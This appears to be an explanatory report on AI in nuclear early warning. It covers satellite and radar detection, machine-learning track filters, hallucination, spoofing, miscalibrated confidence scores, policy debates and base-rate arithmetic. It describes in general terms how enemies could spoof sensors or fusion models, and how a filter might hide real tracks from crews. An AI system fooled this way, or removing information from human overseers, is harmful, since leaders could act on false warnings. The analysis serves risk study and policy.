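# Hallucination, spoofing and unreliable confidence estimates in AI-assisted nuclear detection

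## How a nuclear attack is detected and where AI comes in

Nuclear detection means using sensors and intelligence to find out whether someone has launched a nuclear missile, tested a nuclear device or moved nuclear material. Governments have done this since the 1940s with aircraft, satellites, radars, seismometers and radiation counters, and with people who interpret the readings. Armed forces and their contractors are now adding artificial intelligence, mainly to separate real signals from a growing number of false ones.

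The stakes are highest in the early warning system, which consists of the satellites, radars, computers and staff that detect a missile attack and report it to national leaders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network through which a government warns, orders and controls its nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) puts the American network at more than 250 programmes, sensors and pieces of equipment. A false alarm is a report of an attack, test or weapon that does not exist, whatever the cause, and a leader who believes one may fire real missiles in response. AI might reduce the number of false alarms, but it can also produce them and assign them high confidence. Most of what follows concerns the United States, because far less is public about the Russian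 and Chinese systems.

### From launch to the president

Declassified records, congressional inquiries and former officers have made the outline of the sequence public. The exact timings are secret, and for most steps unclassified accounts differ by a minute or two, so the figures here are rounded. They assume a land-based missile fired from Russia at the United States, which takes about 30 minutes to arrive.

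The missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and their exhaust is so hot that an infrared sensor can detect it from 36,000 kilometres away. Satellites usually detect it within about a minute, once the missile has climbed above any cloud. The main American satellites for this are those of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported on 1 October that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the previous system, which dated from the 1970s, while it prepared to field a new warning architecture.

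The satellites send their measurements to ground stations, where software links successive hot spots into a track, the estimated path of one object. At Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, crews of the 11th Space Warning Squadron have a minute or two to judge whether a track comes from a missile and, if it does, send a warning. Space Operations Command says the squadron's parent unit runs three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. Mobile ground stations are meant to keep warnings coming in degraded conditions. In April 2025, Space Systems Command put a new set of these stations into service, replacing equipment from the 1960s.

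The warning then goes to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that determines whether North America is under attack. Its crew compares the satellite report with any other available data and declares how confident it is that the attack is real. The crew has about three minutes to do this, according to published accounts. Meanwhile, duty officers open a conference call. The Cold War procedure had three levels: a missile display conference, in which the command centres compared what was on their screens, then a threat assessment conference with senior officers, and then a missile attack conference with the president. Nearly all calls ended at the first level.

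Ground radar contributes from around the ten-minute mark. It cannot detect anything below the horizon, so stations in Greenland, Alaska or Britain can confirm the missile only once it has risen into their beams. Combat Forces Command accepted the newest of these radars, the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear in Alaska, into the warning system on 4 December 2025.

If the attack still looks real, the president has to decide whether to fire before the incoming warheads land, an option known as launch on warning. By then, detection and assessment have taken up to ten minutes. Sending an order and launching missiles from their silos takes several more, which leaves perhaps six to ten minutes to hear a briefing and decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center,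 speaks of "mere minutes" in this scenario, though he adds that in others leaders may have days or weeks. A missile from a submarine close to the coast can land within 10 to 15 minutes, which may leave no time to decide.

### Why one type of sensor is not enough

American officers generally do not treat an attack as confirmed until two types of sensor that work on different physics have detected it. The military calls this "dual phenomenology".

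Infrared satellites and radars measure different things, so a natural cause that fools one will seldom fool the other at the same time and place. An infrared satellite measures heat, and has little left to measure once a missile's engines burn out. Sunlight glancing off high cloud, a large fire or a gas flare can also supply heat in the right band, but sunlit cloud doesn't return a warhead-like radar echo. A radar measures radio waves that bounce off a solid body, so it can follow a warhead long after burnout. Satellites, debris and, once, the rising moon have also returned echoes, but the moon has no exhaust plume for an infrared satellite to detect.

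All of the protection comes from the independence of the satellite and radar data, which is weaker than it sounds. Radar detects the missile minutes after the satellite does, so the first warning and the first conference may rest on infrared data alone. The two data streams also meet in a communications link, a display or a piece of software, where a single fault can corrupt both. Engineers call this a common-cause error. An AI model that fuses satellite and radar data is one such meeting point. If a model only cleans up the infrared tracks, the radar data can still contradict its output.

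### Where software decides, and where machine learning enters

The satellites register far more hot spots than people could look at, so for decades software has selected which ones become tracks on a screen. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing systems as semi-automated, with people interpreting what the machines detect and track.

Whether this already counts as AI depends on the definition, which is why experts' statements conflict. The Federation of American Scientists held a workshop of 30 specialists in February 2025 and concluded that AI is already used in early warning and signals processing. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation was counting "classic AI", programs that follow rules written by people, which the United States uses to combine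 data from several command centres. It thought the government was probably exploring machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, but could not tell whether anyone was considering generative AI, which produces text or images. Shanahan presumably meant the newer types. Even if so, his statement is too strong, because the Space Force had by then announced a machine-learning filter for its missile-warning satellites.

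That filter, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, is the best documented case. According to the official account in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply about five real events a month. A real event is an actual missile, normally a test or a rocket fired in another country's war.

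The filter uses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to classify it as real or false while it is still coming in. Sodders reported that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, the filter could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real ones. That would still leave around 240 false tracks for each real one, so crews would still have to pick out the real tracks. The result on real missiles also calls for some caution, because Sodders did not give the number of real tracks in the study. If the mix matched daily operations, there were only about 83, and a filter that misses 1% of real missiles would still have about a 43% chance of catching all 83. The team may well have used a higher proportion of real tracks, which would make the result stronger.

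The defence contractor Northrop Grumman built the software. John Stengel, one of the company's directors, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the Space Force needed it because sensors become more sensitive as they improve, and so produce more false tracks. He said the system marks a doubtful track as probably not a missile but still shows it to the operator, who decides. The Space Force, however, describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see at all. The difference matters for safety because a crew can overrule a mistake if the track is shown to them, but if the system filters tracks out, a real missile that the model takes for noise may never reach their screen.

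The software's current status is unclear. The Space Force expected to accept it by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also said it would start running in the SBIRS ground stations that year. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop appears to have announced either step, and Agahi, writing in late 2026, still describes the software as something Northrop was developing in 2024 that might help "if successful". On an undated web page, *Ground Systems*, Northrop promises a 70% reduction in false missile tracks instead of 80% and doesn't explain the difference.

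A separate programme has reached the operators. On 23 September 2025 the squadron at Buckley accepted new processing software called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which turns raw infrared data into tracks and warnings. The developer, SciTec (2025), claims "AI/ML throughout the stack" and a dramatic gain in sensitivity, enough to detect stealthier missiles sooner. Space Systems Command's account of the delivery mentions better sensor processing and faster detection but no machine learning. So the public evidence that machine learning now runs in live American missile warning is one vendor's press release. The claim is probably true, since SciTec would have little reason to invent something its own customer could read and check, but the release doesn't specify which decisions the models make. If Stengel is right about sensitivity, the gain also means more false tracks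 to filter.

Signature matching is further from use, as far as is publicly known. A model would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch, roughly how its brightness changes over time and across wavelengths, with those of known missiles. Agahi says AI could do this and also spot odd sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. Detecting broken instruments deserves more attention than it gets, because many past false alarms began with a technical failure.

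Intelligence summaries lie outside the half-hour sequence but affect how people interpret it. An officer who has spent the week reading that an attack is likely will see an ambiguous track differently from one who has not. For this reason, Shanahan considers language models a more immediate risk than anything inside NC3. Federal agencies are trying them out, and the models' output can enter broader assessments without attribution, so the people who make nuclear decisions may not know that a model shaped what they read. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

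All of this is limited evidence of what militaries will do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls the evidence on how they will bring AI into their nuclear systems "nascent", at best.

### The Pentagon's request for a fusion engine

For sensor fusion, at least, the Pentagon has publicly described in detail what it wants. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, invited proposals for software to turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is for a prototype, not a fielded warning system, and it never mentions nuclear warning.

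The software would take in live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, and look for connections among them that human analysts would miss. It would also update models of foreign weapons' performance in real time. DIU wants new data to appear on a display or in a query within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. Normal traffic is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes.

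The output is to include alerts with confidence scores, the reasoning behind the alerts and the origin of the data. DIU wants the alerts to support three workflows. With an "analyst in the loop", a person approves the result before any action follows. With a "human on the loop", the process runs by itself, but a person watches and can step in. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to other machines, and DIU asks for fast machine-to-machine connections that can drive command-and-control systems. Five seconds hardly matters to a crew that has a minute or two to think, but it matters a good deal if the next step is another program, because nobody can examine an alert in that time.

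DIU's requirements give figures for delay and data volume, but not for how often an alert may be wrong or how closely confidence scores must match results. Vendors earn credit for "significant" improvements in accuracy over existing systems, but DIU doesn't say how large an improvement must be. DIU also wants high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects when the data are degraded, although degraded data should lower a well-calibrated confidence score. None of this is unusual for an opening request, and the winning firms may get stricter terms later.

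*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where crews must quickly decide which incoming weapons to shoot at. Agahi discusses it as part of the modernisation of nuclear warning. That link is an inference, though a plausible one, because the satellites and radars that track missiles serve both purposes. Vendors must first demonstrate their product in an unclassified test environment. A successful prototype can then lead to a production contract without a new competition, so it may enter use sooner than might be expected of a prototype.

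### Tests, radiation and cargo

Missile warning is the urgent branch of nuclear detection. The others work over hours, days or weeks.

Analysts look for nuclear tests by monitoring seismic waves, sound in the air and the sea, and radioactive particles and gases. In the United States, the Air Force Technical Applications Center does this with more than 3,600 sensors. One of its methods counts beta particles and gamma rays that arrive together, which lets analysts identify radioactive isotopes. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator (2025), a joint programme of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that one of its fellows, Brian Wright, had trained neural networks to do in under six seconds what takes a team a week. The centre's commander ordered the networks into operational use. Wright said they had limitations, and that he expected to give them much of the non-critical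 analysis while people continued to handle the most important data. The announcement praises the networks' accuracy but gives no figure.

Radiation detectors at ports and borders scan vehicles and containers for nuclear material, and have to distinguish it from harmless, slightly radioactive cargo such as ceramics or cat litter. Intelligence analysts use documents, images and intercepted messages to infer whether a ship is carrying what its papers list or parts for a nuclear weapon.

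These branches are useful for judging AI in missile warning because more of their data and test results are public. The comparison is limited, though, because missile warning crews have less opportunity to check AI output. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about output that people can check without time pressure. A laboratory can rerun a sample to check which isotope it contains, but a crew at Buckley cannot repeat a launch to check a warning.

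### Hallucination, spoofing and confidence scores

A system in any of these branches can go wrong in ways that look the same on a screen and have different causes.

A hallucination is a confident model output that the input does not support. The term became common for language models that make up facts, but it also applies to detectors. Suppose a model has learned from recorded launches that a bright, growing, moving spot is a missile plume. When sunlight reflects off the edge of a high cloud, the model reports a missile, although nobody has tampered with the system or its input.

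Spoofing means feeding a sensor or model false signals so that it reports what the deceiver wants. For example, an enemy can transmit radio pulses timed to imitate radar echoes, which can make a radar show a warhead where there is none even when its software is working as designed.

A confidence score is the number a system attaches to an output to indicate how likely that output is to be right. Judging whether the scores are accurate takes a run of results, because a score can be wrong even when the output is right. For example, a system might correctly report a launch with 99% confidence. If only seven in ten alerts with that score turn out to be true, the score was far too high, and the officers who saw it succeed will trust the next one more than they should. Similarly, one false alarm with a score of 60% doesn't prove the score was bad, since four in ten such alerts should be false.

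Spoofing and unreliable confidence estimates combine. A model's confidence score often reflects how closely an input resembles its training examples. A competent deceiver tries to create that resemblance, so a good spoof may well receive a high score.

Policy writing does not always distinguish hallucination from spoofing. An essay in Foreign Affairs argues that people must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent "hallucinations and spoofing", but it defines both as language models predicting "inaccurate patterns or facts", which describes only hallucination. The distinction matters to the essay's argument because engineers can in principle train a model not to mistake clouds for missiles, but an enemy who spoofs it will study the improved model and try something else.

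## Three views on AI in nuclear warning

The disagreement is about using AI in the steps before an order to launch a nuclear strike, when software selects tracks, rates how closely they resemble missiles and helps produce the reports that officers read. Almost nobody wants a machine to give the order itself. Some specialists would keep AI out of early warning. Others, including the commanders of American nuclear forces, expect it to give leaders better information and more time. A third group would judge each system separately and accept only those that meet a stated standard of reliability. Several of the people quoted below hold parts of more than one view.

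### Keep AI out of early warning

Erin Dumbacher's Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) makes the fullest public case for excluding AI from nuclear warning, and it treats hallucination and spoofing as one problem. Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues mainly from the lack of training data. The best AI systems learn from comprehensive sets of examples that people have cross-checked. No such set exists for nuclear attacks, because there have been none since Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. A detector would probably have to learn from missile tests, space-tracking records and synthetic data (examples produced by a simulation or another model), so its training would depend on engineers' assumptions about what a nuclear attack looks like.

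Engineers would also have to build defences against hallucinations and "inaccurate confidence assessments", which Dumbacher calls significant technical hurdles. NORAD's crew must tell leaders how sure it is that an attack is real, and a model's confidence score could shape that judgement. The crew would also find the model hard to correct. An officer may not be able to find out why it classified a track as a missile, because its internal logic is opaque, and Dumbacher cites research in which people with average knowledge of AI tended to defer to its output.

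Dumbacher's historical example is the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), the system had mistaken unusual sunbeams passing through clouds for five missiles. Petrov doubted that the United States would attack with only five, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. Dumbacher argues that a hallucinating model could put American officers in his position. They might have less information to judge by than he did if they could not tell what had led the model to its conclusion.

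The essay's title refers to another danger, that the evidence officials use to check an alarm may be fake. After a warning, they may look at satellite images of military bases, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Deepfakes (convincingly altered video, images or audio) can contaminate several of these sources. One in 2022 showed Ukraine's president telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and another in 2023 led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had declared full mobilisation. An American leader who had just watched such a video might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

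Dumbacher does not object to military AI in general. AI already makes it easier to schedule maintenance on destroyers, and it could help analysts compare photographs of bombers on an airfield from one day to the next. Within NC3, she would limit AI and automation to cybersecurity, business processes and analytics, and simple tasks such as switching on backup power. People would still report incoming missiles, and confirming a warning from satellite or radar data would stay only partially automated. That seems to allow the older software that already selects tracks, but not a machine-learning filter that removes them.

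Excluding AI could make warning slower, and Dumbacher accepts that. She thinks accuracy should take precedence over speed because the United States could still retaliate after absorbing a strike. Current policy already allows a president to wait until a weapon has landed before deciding. She would consider rules that create more time, such as a required period for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a decision.

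Dumbacher doesn't make clear how permanent the exclusion should be. In one passage she says people must control early warning until engineers can prevent hallucination and spoofing. In another she lists early warning among the areas that should be off limits and gives no end date. If the ban is conditional, someone has to decide what evidence would lift it, and her position is closer to that of the people who want a standard than her headline suggests.

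Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, reaches a similar conclusion but puts more weight on novelty. He made his argument in a 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported. A model tends to do well on inputs that resemble its training data but can fail badly under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. In a crisis an enemy might jam satellites, move its forces and fire conventional missiles all at once, a combination that no training data would include. Scharre said that people can adapt to conditions they have never met but AI cannot, so he expects an AI system to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis.

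Scharre argues that this is worse because the system's earlier performance would give no warning. It might be accurate through years of peace and hallucinate only when a crisis produced conditions it had never encountered. By then the crew would have stopped checking it because of its good record. Scharre compares the system to self-driving cars, which have abundant real-world data to learn from and have still driven into parked cars, fire trucks and pedestrians. Society may tolerate that rate of error on the road, he said, but nuclear command and control requires "zero tolerance for failures".

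### Use AI to reduce false alarms and gain time

General Anthony Cotton made the official case for AI in October 2024, when he led US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. He told a conference of military intelligence technologists that his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) based much of his argument on the poor state of the data. Staff still enter information by hand, different systems store it in incompatible formats, and leaders may receive an incomplete or contradictory picture. AI could process far more of this information, and sooner. Cotton added that the military must never let AI make the decisions. He also asked for research into how errors might cascade through AI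 models and into the indirect ways AI might enter nuclear decision-making.

In March 2025 Cotton told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). He spoke about decision support in general and did not mention false alarms. His successor, Richard Correll, has kept up the emphasis on technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*.

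Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the debate, applied the argument directly to missile warning. She is a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer who has also worked for Anduril, a defence company enthusiastic about AI. She argued that every minute officers spend working out what is happening leaves them a minute less to decide what to do. She wants computers to take over any part of the work they can do faster, such as recognising patterns, classifying objects and calculating flight paths. People would then have more time for the judgements only they can make.

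If software cut NORAD's assessment from three minutes to one, and the president got both of those minutes, a six-minute decision window would grow to eight. The software would have to sort and compare data faster, because ground radar could not report any sooner. Messmer, writing for the British think tank Chatham House, thinks the extra time could allow leaders to de-escalate, and that AI in early warning could therefore reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

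The other expected benefit is fewer false alarms. Supporters can point out that the existing warning system also produces them, and that the Cold War's false alarms happened without machine learning. Each false track takes up a crew's attention, and each one that a crew believes may set off a conference call. Agahi argues that a good filter would let operators concentrate on the credible tracks. She also expects satellite and radar data to outgrow what analysts can process in a crisis, in which case a warning system without AI would become less effective than it is today.

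Agahi writes for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so this view has support outside the armed forces and their suppliers. The civilian writers also state the risks more fully than the military ones. Agahi separates detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from judging whether the launch is a threat, which depends on political and military context that a model may lack. She cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American forces were using AI to help identify targets in that war, and Agahi treats the strike as an example of what can happen when people do not adequately verify the intelligence behind an AI assessment. The Minab case involved choosing targets, so it is more relevant to how people use AI output than to missile detection.

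Messmer goes further and accepts most of Scharre's premise. She says a nuclear crisis has all the elements of a situation AI cannot handle, because it is rare, depends on context and offers little data. She still sees promise in early warning, provided governments first understand the risks better.

In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) proposes four safeguards that would keep the benefits of AI. Decision-makers should always be able to check an AI conclusion against independent sources. Several models trained on different data could reduce the damage from one bad data set. The warning system should keep working if the AI fails or someone switches it off. Governments should use the time that AI saves to deliberate rather than to respond faster.

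### Admit only what meets a stated standard

The main source for this position is the Federation of American Scientists, whose second, larger meeting in February 2026 had more than 60 participants. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the participants' view that choosing between "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" camps is not useful, because AI is already part of the nuclear enterprise. They preferred to ask whether each use raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war. They listed eight kinds of use, from weapons research to directing forces, and thought the risk varied greatly among them. Research might carry relatively little risk, while support for leaders' decisions could carry extreme risk.

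The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop found no agreed American method for measuring the risk. According to the Federation, the government had neither guidance nor metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3, and no way to compare AI with other ways of achieving the same goal. A government can also give its leaders more time by changing its doctrine, as Dumbacher proposes, or by reorganising its staff or making simpler technical upgrades. The Federation wants officials to assess these alternatives before they adopt AI, since some may achieve as much at lower risk.

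Participants at both meetings also doubted that the time AI saves would give leaders longer to decide. In 2025 some feared that faster analysis would encourage both sides to make faster decisions, which would speed up a conflict. If so, a president could have less time even if the tool worked as designed. A panellist in 2026 argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels slows everyone down.

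The Federation of American Scientists proposes a testing regime specific to nuclear systems, covering reliability, deliberate attack and how well people and machines perform together. A separate Federation memo by a policy fellow, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, suggests which agencies should draft the standard and which should apply it. Both documents leave the detailed work to government. The case for acting soon is that NC3 modernisation is at an early stage. Much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI, so officials can still write requirements before suppliers deliver the new systems.

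Hays, a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, roughly ranks uses of AI by risk. He puts routine monitoring of early warning sensors in the lowest class. The middle class includes software that sorts and prioritises information in command centres, because it affects what leaders see. The highest class is automated threat assessment that relies on opaque or unverified models and leaves people less time to decide. By this ranking, a program that looks for broken sensors should be fairly easy to approve. The Space Force's false-track filter belongs in the middle class if it hides tracks from operators. A fusion model that estimated the likelihood of an attack for NORAD would belong in the highest class unless somebody could verify it.

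Hays also wants commanders to be able to understand why a system reached its assessment, independent testers to attack it the way an enemy would, and checks to continue after it enters service. He considers any system that lacks transparency or outside scrutiny an unacceptable risk in nuclear operations, whatever its test scores. That condition would exclude many of today's neural networks, so in practice Hays's position may be close to Dumbacher's on the most sensitive uses.

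People who favour a standard disagree on how strict it should be for early warning. The 2025 workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, at least for rule-based programs that combine data streams. The 2026 roundtable warned that AI that integrates data from early warning sites could make accidental error more likely, and the memo says the stakes there are much higher than in stockpile work. Part of the difference comes from the type of AI, since a program that follows written rules is easier to test than one that has learned its own. But even a simple program can pass on a false report of an attack, so the standard has to account for a system's purpose as well as its design.

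### What governments have promised

Four of the five major nuclear powers have promised that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Higgins lists the United States, France, Britain and China, but not Russia. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this principle in November 2024, according to the White House readout quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*. Theirs was a political statement, not a treaty. The Federation's 2025 workshop noted that governments have no shared understanding of what human control means in practice.

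AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that Biden and Xi could make these promises easily because neither would ever have handed a nuclear decision to a machine. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study doesn't rule out secret work, but it suggests that the promises cover something neither government planned to do.

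A launch decision also depends on the steps that lead to it, which Shanahan describes as a process involving many interdependent systems. Suppose a model mistakes sunlit cloud for a group of missiles and gives the detection a score of 99%. NORAD's crew believes it and declares high confidence, and the president orders a launch before radar can confirm or contradict the report. The government would have kept its promise that a human makes the decision, but the president would have been responding to an attack that never happened.

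The American commitment is wider than the others. In his March 2025 statement to the Senate, Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Warning data certainly inform such decisions. But the promise requires only that a person be involved, even if the information that person sees is wrong, so a crew member who approves a false track would still satisfy it. It is less clear whether the promise covers a filter that removes a real track before anyone sees it, because the crew member would then have nothing to approve.

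In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section mentions the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The last two protect orders sent to the forces, and none of the three refers to warnings sent to decision-makers. A broad reading of "the integrity of nuclear safeguards" might include early warning, but the section sets no limit on errors and no test for a detector. The Federation of American Scientists memo concludes that AI raises problems beyond keeping a human in the loop.

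*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), a United Nations resolution, is the text that comes closest to covering warning data. In it, the General Assembly demanded on 1 December 2025 that states keep NC3 systems under human control and oversight until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The demand applies to the systems themselves as well as the final decision. Those systems include early warning under the American definition, because the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists detection, warning and attack characterisation among the five functions of NC3.

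The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine, must have abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the measure as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. American diplomats objected to a companion resolution on military AI because they feared it would lead to a global governance regime for the technology.

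Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The governments that run the warning systems have promised human control of nuclear launches but declined to support the one text that extends that control to the data used in launch decisions. Even that text sets no standard for how accurate the data must be.

### The facts that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about values. A filter strict enough to remove nearly all false tracks may also remove a real one, and people differ on whether they fear a false alarm or a missed attack more. Evidence cannot settle that difference, but it can help answer six other questions.

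The first question is whether a detector can learn to recognise an attack that nobody has recorded. Dumbacher and Scharre think it cannot. Supporters can reply that a missile engine burns much the same in a test as in a war, so test launches may provide most of the training data a model needs. This reply is stronger for a model that identifies exhaust plumes than for one that assesses whether an attack is under way, because that assessment also depends on the pattern of launches and the enemy's intentions.

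Confidence scores are also disputed. If a model's score fell reliably whenever the input was unfamiliar, the system could refer those cases to people, which would address much of Scharre's fear about novelty. But if the score stayed high, the crew would get the most misleading advice when accuracy mattered most.

Language models raise a separate problem because they can invent findings. Cotton wants AI to help assemble information for leaders, while Shanahan worries that its output will enter intelligence assessments without being labeled as AI-generated. The risk depends on how often current models invent findings and whether analysts can trace each statement to a source in the time available.

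An enemy will also try to deceive the system. Supporters count on sensor fusion to expose a false signal in one sensor by comparing it with the others. Opponents expect the fusion model to become a single target whose failure would corrupt the entire assessment. Which side is right depends on how hard it is to fake signals that agree across sensors, and on whether the model can detect the attempt.

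All three views depend on people to catch the machines' errors. Dumbacher relies on trained staff to interpret the sensors, Cotton on a human decision in the loop, and the Federation on teams that testers have observed under pressure. If officers routinely accept the software's output, official promises of human control offer little protection against a false warning.

The last question is whether anyone can show that a system is reliable enough before it enters service. The Federation's position depends on this being possible, because a standard is useful only if peacetime tests can predict performance in a crisis. If no test can do that, the demand for proof has the same effect as Dumbacher's ban. But a system that passed a good enough test might satisfy even her condition that engineers first solve hallucination and spoofing.

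## Why an alarm about a rare event is usually false

Even a very reliable detector will give mostly false alarms if it watches for something that almost never happens. This follows from simple arithmetic, which applies to radars, people and neural networks. It also explains why armed forces want two types of sensor, and what they could lose by passing data from both through one AI model.

### What one alarm is worth

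The base rate of an event is how often it happens at all, before any sensor reports it. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the base rate with the evidence from a sensor. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

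The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm when there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm when there is none.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900. The odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 999,999, and multiplying them by 9,900 gives about 1 to 101. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is therefore about 1%.

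Counting days gives the same answer. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one attack on average, and the detector would almost certainly catch it. The detector would also give about 100 false alarms in that time, and an officer could not tell from an alarm alone whether it was real.

Nobody knows the true base rate, and it changes with politics. If a severe crisis raised the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 on a given day, the probability that the same alarm was real would be about 91%. But jamming and conventional missile fire during a crisis may also cause more false alarms. If false alarms occurred on 1 day in 1,000, the probability would drop back to about 50%. An officer therefore cannot judge an alarm without also judging how likely an attack was that day. A model's confidence score must also be corrected for how rare attacks are.

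### Two sensors and the faults they share

If a second sensor of the same quality also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, the odds of an attack go up by another factor of 9,900, to about 98 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. This is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology, the American practice of waiting for both a satellite and a radar to detect an attack.

This result depends heavily on the sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, perhaps because both send their data through the same faulty computer. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.1 = 9.9, and the probability of an attack falls to about 9%.

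| Sensors that must give an alarm | False alarms in a million days | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two, sharing 1% of the first's false alarms | 1 | 50% |
| Two, sharing 10% | 10 | 9% |
| Two, sharing all | 100 | 1% |

Common-cause errors like this are hard to find because each sensor can perform as well as before when engineers test it alone. In the 10% case, the second sensor may still give a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000. Only a test of both sensors together would show that their errors coincide. An enemy would deliberately create the same overlap by deceiving both sensors at once.

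Combining all the sensor data in one AI model can remove the protection that independent sensors provide, even if the sensors share no fault. Two independent sensors would both give a false alarm on 1 day in 100 million, or about once in 270,000 years. Suppose a fusion model reads both sensors and falsely reports an attack on 1 day in 100,000, a tenth as often as either sensor alone. An alarm from the model would still be real only about 9% of the time, compared with 99% if both sensors had to give an alarm.

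Fusion might also let a model detect an attack from a faint infrared signal and a faint radar echo that agree in time and place, when neither would have triggered an alarm alone. It becomes a problem if the fused picture replaces the separate displays. If crews can still see the satellite and radar data by other routes, they can use them to check the model.

### Moving the threshold

Requiring both sensors to give an alarm increases the share of missed attacks, because an attack that either sensor misses goes unreported. In the illustration, that share doubles from 1% to 2%.

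Any single detector involves a similar trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. It measures how closely a signal resembles a missile and gives an alarm above some threshold. Suppose engineers lower the threshold so that the detector catches 99.9% of attacks but gives false alarms on 1 day in 1,000. An alarm is then real only 0.1% of the time. If they raise the threshold until false alarms come on 1 day in 100,000, an alarm is real about 8% of the time, but the detector might miss one attack in ten. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the same trade-off in American satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without flooding the system with irrelevant detections, and called the balance "a continuing problem".

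This is why a claim that AI improves "accuracy" is not very informative. People who fear accidental war can mean that it removes false tracks, while people who fear a surprise attack can mean that it detects fainter missiles. Both may be describing the same software at different thresholds. The detector itself has improved only if one kind of error falls while the other stays the same or falls too. The Space Force claims this for its false-track filter. SciTec claims that its new processing software is more sensitive, which concerns only missed launches.

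Accuracy, the share of days on which the detector is right, is misleading here because a detector that was switched off would score higher. It would be right on 99.9999% of days, compared with 99.99% for the detector in the illustration.

### How often the conferences met

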